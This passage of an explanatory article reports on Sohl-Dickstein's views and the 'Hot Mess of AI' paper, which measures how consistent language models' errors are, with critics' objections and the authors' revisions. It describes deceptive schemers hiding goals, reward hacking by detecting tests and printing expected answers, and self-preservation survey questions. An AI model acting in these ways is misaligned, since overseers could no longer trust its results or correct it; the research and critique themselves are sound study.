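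After talking to people at other companies, he also thought it quite likely that AI would solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within about six months. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous ones. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere". The main result has a machine-checked proof. The disproof came almost 16 months after the talk, so it confirms his view of what AI could do but doesn't show that he had the date right.

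His audience questioned whether such progress would lead to AGI. One person asked whether models might do well on benchmarks and still be of little use, because the tests don't measure what people care about. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that this was hard to rule out. He relied partly on his own impressions and partly on models' improvement on every kind of test. He argued that anyone who thinks an essential ability is missing should be able to measure it. That is a demanding standard, since some abilities, such as good judgement over several years, may be important but very hard to test.

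Another person pointed out that exponential growth often levels off, as in an epidemic. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that it must eventually, but he thought AI would reach human level first, because energy would not become a physical limit until AI used roughly 10,000 times as much as it did then.

### What he tells researchers to do

Sohl-Dickstein gave the talk because of a conversation with a graduate student. The student expected AGI in about three years, but then described plans to finish a PhD in two years, do a postdoc and look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein urged his listeners to make their plans match their beliefs.

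By the time a researcher finishes a two-year project, an AI might be able to do it in three days. He therefore recommended focused projects in fairly large teams, which can move quickly, though he found it horrifying that this discourages open-ended exploration. He also favoured work that becomes more useful as AI improves, such as building basic datasets or setting the questions that later researchers will ask. He considers it a bad sign if everyone who hears about a project thinks it is a good idea, because about ten other people are probably already doing it. Since AGI would make every career risky, he saw less reason to choose a safe option over an exciting one.

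Several of the subjects he recommended concern the dangers in his 2023 essay. He said safety research was still a small field, without even a consistent way of classifying the risks. He thought too few people were studying how groups of AI agents behave. In work not yet published, he and his colleagues had found that organisations of AI agents were more capable than single agents and generally less aligned. He also recommended work on giving people fair access to AI and to the wealth it creates, which he expected to be very hard and politically toxic.

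He told his listeners that they had a great deal of influence, because small choices made early in an exponential process can have very large effects. He said these choices included where they worked and whether they described a new ability as an achievement or a risk. He thought government offered unusual leverage. Officials badly need people who understand the technology, but few apply because the work is stressful, pays less and leaves no time for research.

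## Do measurements on AI models support the theory?

Measurements support part of the theory. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sohl-Dickstein, Alexander Hägele and three colleagues gave language models the same tasks many times and measured how consistent their mistakes were. The mistakes became less consistent when the models reasoned or acted for longer, but making the models larger had mixed effects on consistency. The team did the research through the Anthropic Fellows Program in the summer of 2025 and released the paper in January 2026, followed by a blog post in February.

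### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

An AI could fail by doing the same wrong thing every time, as a machine with the wrong goal might, or it could fail differently on each attempt. To measure how much of each was happening, the researchers split a model's average error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats in the same direction on every attempt, and variance is the part that differs from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

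error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose that the right answer to a question is 0, and that three models each answer it four times.

| Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The first two models have the same total error, but only the first makes the same mistake every time. The third model's answers are always too high, by varying amounts.

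For multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the leading models to give a probability for each option. Their main error score was cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option. It splits in a similar way:

average of −log(probability of the right option) = KL-bias + KL-variance

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. KL-bias is the score that the model's average answer, calculated as a geometric mean, would receive. KL-variance is how far individual attempts typically are from that average. A version based on squared errors gave similar results.

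Error-incoherence is much narrower than coherence in the 2023 essay. It is closer to one of the essay's suggestions for further work, checking how much a model's performance changes with the random seed. It can also only be measured on questions with a right answer, so researchers can't use it to study open-ended goals.

### The models and tasks

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. These were models of summer 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. The tested models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and a wide range of academic subjects (MMLU). In SWE-Bench they worked as agents to repair real software, and automated tests checked the repairs. They also answered safety questions, such as whether they would want to preserve themselves or would accept changes to their training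 objective.

The researchers ran each question or task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, they wrote ten versions of the prompt with different worked examples and collected three answers to each version, so variance included sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. They found that 30 attempts were enough for stable averages over a set of questions, but not necessarily for a single question.

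### Longer tasks produced less consistent mistakes

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the work for every task and frontier model the researchers measured. They measured length by the amount of reasoning for multiple-choice questions and by the number of actions for coding. Bias and variance both increased on the questions that took longest, but variance increased faster. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a safety question about being disconnected, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

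In these tests, bias means consistent error, which can occur without misalignment. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a physics question has high bias, and harder questions could easily have produced more errors of that kind. The result was therefore not as trivially obvious as one LessWrong commenter thought, who reasoned that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and that there is no reason to expect more misalignment.

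Difficulty could still be the explanation, since models reason for longer on harder questions. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests that longer attempts would give more varied answers no matter who was answering. For many questions, a short plausible argument can justify only a few of the options, while a long one can justify more. The comparison within each question can't rule this out, because it controls for the question's difficulty but not for the range of answers that long arguments can support.

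Length alone probably doesn't cause error-incoherence. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect a larger budget helps a model go back and correct its mistakes. An attempt that runs unusually long for its question may instead mean the model is struggling.

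The paper does not identify a mechanism. Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes an agent that loses track of something it read much earlier from one that never looks for the information it needs and one whose values are wrong. Its author expects the first kind to account for most of the effect of length, but reports no experiments. Researchers could test this by repeating the relevant information just before the model decides and checking whether it still goes wrong.

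### Larger models were not consistently more or less coherent

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, so the results on model size test it more directly than those on length. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the study reasoned about them, then tested smaller models from the same family. Both bias and variance fell as the models grew. On easy questions variance fell faster, so error-incoherence went down. In the hardest group bias fell faster, so variance made up a greater share of the larger models' error, even though they made fewer mistakes. Google's Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama3 models did not show the increase in error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions.

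According to the abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In a February 2026 critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM calls this selective. He points out that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the fifth, and he thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. His first version also exaggerated, saying that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, and he softened this after a commenter, David Johnston, objected.

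Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three experimental settings showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those two is the 2023 survey of people's opinions, which the paper reprints. The other is an experiment on very small models that the researchers trained themselves. The third setting, the only one that measured language models, had mixed results.

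Overall, he concluded more cautiously that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more or less coherent on a fixed task, while longer tasks reliably make them less coherent. Since people will give smarter models longer tasks, he expects errors to become less coherent on balance. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a task that is long and hard for one model may be easy for its successor, and larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. The outcome depends on whether people make tasks harder faster than models improve. Now that METR's time horizons have grown, researchers could repeat the experiment on much longer tasks.

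### The toy optimiser

In the experiment on small models, the researchers tested whether a model learns the right goal before or after it learns to pursue a goal reliably. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions by taking small steps downhill. They recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained language-model-style networks to predict the next step. The networks had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

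They then started each network from 4,096 points and let it take 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Bias measured how far the final positions were, on average, from the true lowest point, and variance measured how scattered they were. Both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers concluded that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

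RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than from pursuing a different goal, so he thinks the result provides almost no evidence about superintelligent machines that might pursue one. Sohl-Dickstein answers that recent progress in AI rests on trends that researchers found in toy systems and that continued to hold in intelligent models. He expects such measurements to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do, a view he also drew from his years in computational neuroscience.

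He is right that trends from small models have often held up, but the toy experiment included only one goal. Every training example came from a program heading for the correct point, so the networks had little chance to learn a wrong goal and pursue it well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how reliability grows with model size than about how often training produces the wrong goal.

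The researchers also tested averaging as a way to reduce variance. They had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups. Averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. If the third model in the table gave its answers of 1 and 3 at random, averaging four of them would cut its variance from 1 to 0.25 and its error-incoherence from 0.2 to about 0.06. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

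### Are language models optimisers?

The authors also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds, because language models are dynamical systems, not optimisers. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule. A language model is one because each word it produces affects what it produces next. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps serve to improve one fixed score. The authors argue that making every step of a complicated system do this requires a vast number of constraints, which often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Optimisers of a fixed score have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that the probability of picking one at random is zero. The authors add that small errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

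RobertM calls the measure-zero argument vacuous and presents a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model. The rebuttal is that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, but companies train systems to be useful rather than picking them at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with all of this and said it was his point, since developers have to work hard for almost every property they want.

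RobertM had already argued that developers are working very hard to build AIs that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answers that they are trying to reduce the total number of errors, but are doing little to influence how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. The distinction is fair, but the measure-zero argument then adds little. Systems with exactly the right goal are just as rare as systems that pursue any goal perfectly, so the argument can't show which of the two properties training will produce first.

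### What the critics objected to and what the authors changed

The authors predicted that future AIs would sometimes cause industrial accidents but be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. RobertM mainly objects that the experiments can't support this prediction, because the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word.

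He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It almost never makes a mistake, but variance accounts for at least 99.9% of its error, so it counts as extremely incoherent. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The scoring of SWE-Bench shows the same problem. If a model passes a particular test in a fraction p of its attempts, bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence on that test is therefore p, the model's success rate. A model that passes 95% of the time, which most people would call reliable, gets an incoherence score of 0.95.

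Another commenter noted that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. In many games, a perfect player must choose moves at random to stay unpredictable, and a measure of consistency could wrongly count this as noise.

Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but said he would much prefer RobertM's nearly perfect model to one with mostly consistent errors. If the nearly perfect model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, he said, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. Johnston similarly argued that a very capable machine with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it has a clear goal and is able to achieve it. High variance is therefore some evidence that a model is confused rather than scheming. He thought a fair summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that this will be true of much more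 capable AI.

RobertM also says that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, AIs that behave well until they have an opportunity to act on a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want, which would count as bias. But the tests would detect this bias only if they included a situation in which the AI acted on its goal. Otherwise, the schemer's recorded errors would be ordinary mistakes, so its error-incoherence could be high, and low measured bias would not rule out scheming.

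In their first reply, the authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They acknowledged that they had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They also agreed that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially of superintelligence. In a later reply, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the paper. He called parts of it sloppy and took the blame.

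The revised blog post states throughout that the measure concerns the share of error due to variance. A heading that said greater scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" now refers only to the coherence of errors. The revised post also omits a claim that the results shift the priorities of alignment research, and it has a new section on the method's limits. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* changed less. The earlier version, on the ICLR website, says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised version says that their failures become more incoherent. Both make the same prediction about industrial accidents.

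### When the training objective is wrong

Even if variance comes to dominate in experiments like these, it might not in practice, because real training objectives are often flawed. The paper divides bias into two parts:

bias = failure to learn the training objective + error in the training objective

Suppose a company wants an AI to write working software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. If the AI consistently fails the tests, it has not learned the training objective, but if it passes them by detecting the tests and printing the expected answers, it has learned the objective very well and the objective was wrong. Goal misspecification means training an AI towards an objective that differs from the intended one. Reward hacking means exploiting that difference to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both are versions of the proxy problem in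 Sohl-Dickstein's 2022 essay on Goodhart's law.

As models become more capable, the authors expect variance and the failure to learn the objective to shrink towards zero. Better learning doesn't correct a flaw in the objective itself, so that flaw could eventually account for nearly all of a model's error. For example, suppose the flawed objective and the failure to learn it each add 1 to a model's bias, and its variance is 4. Its bias² is (1 + 1)² = 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. If its successor has the same flawed objective, but the failure to learn adds only 0.1 and the variance is 0.4, its bias² is 1.21 and its error-incoherence is about 0.25. With further improvement, error-incoherence would approach zero.

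The authors believe their tasks had no serious misspecification, so the experiments don't show how large this effect is. They say it worries them, and they want alignment researchers to give more attention to reward hacking and goal misspecification. This limits how far the results count against the paperclip story. In the paper's terms, the fault in that story lies in the objective the factory's owner set, and the authors expect this kind of error to persist in capable models.
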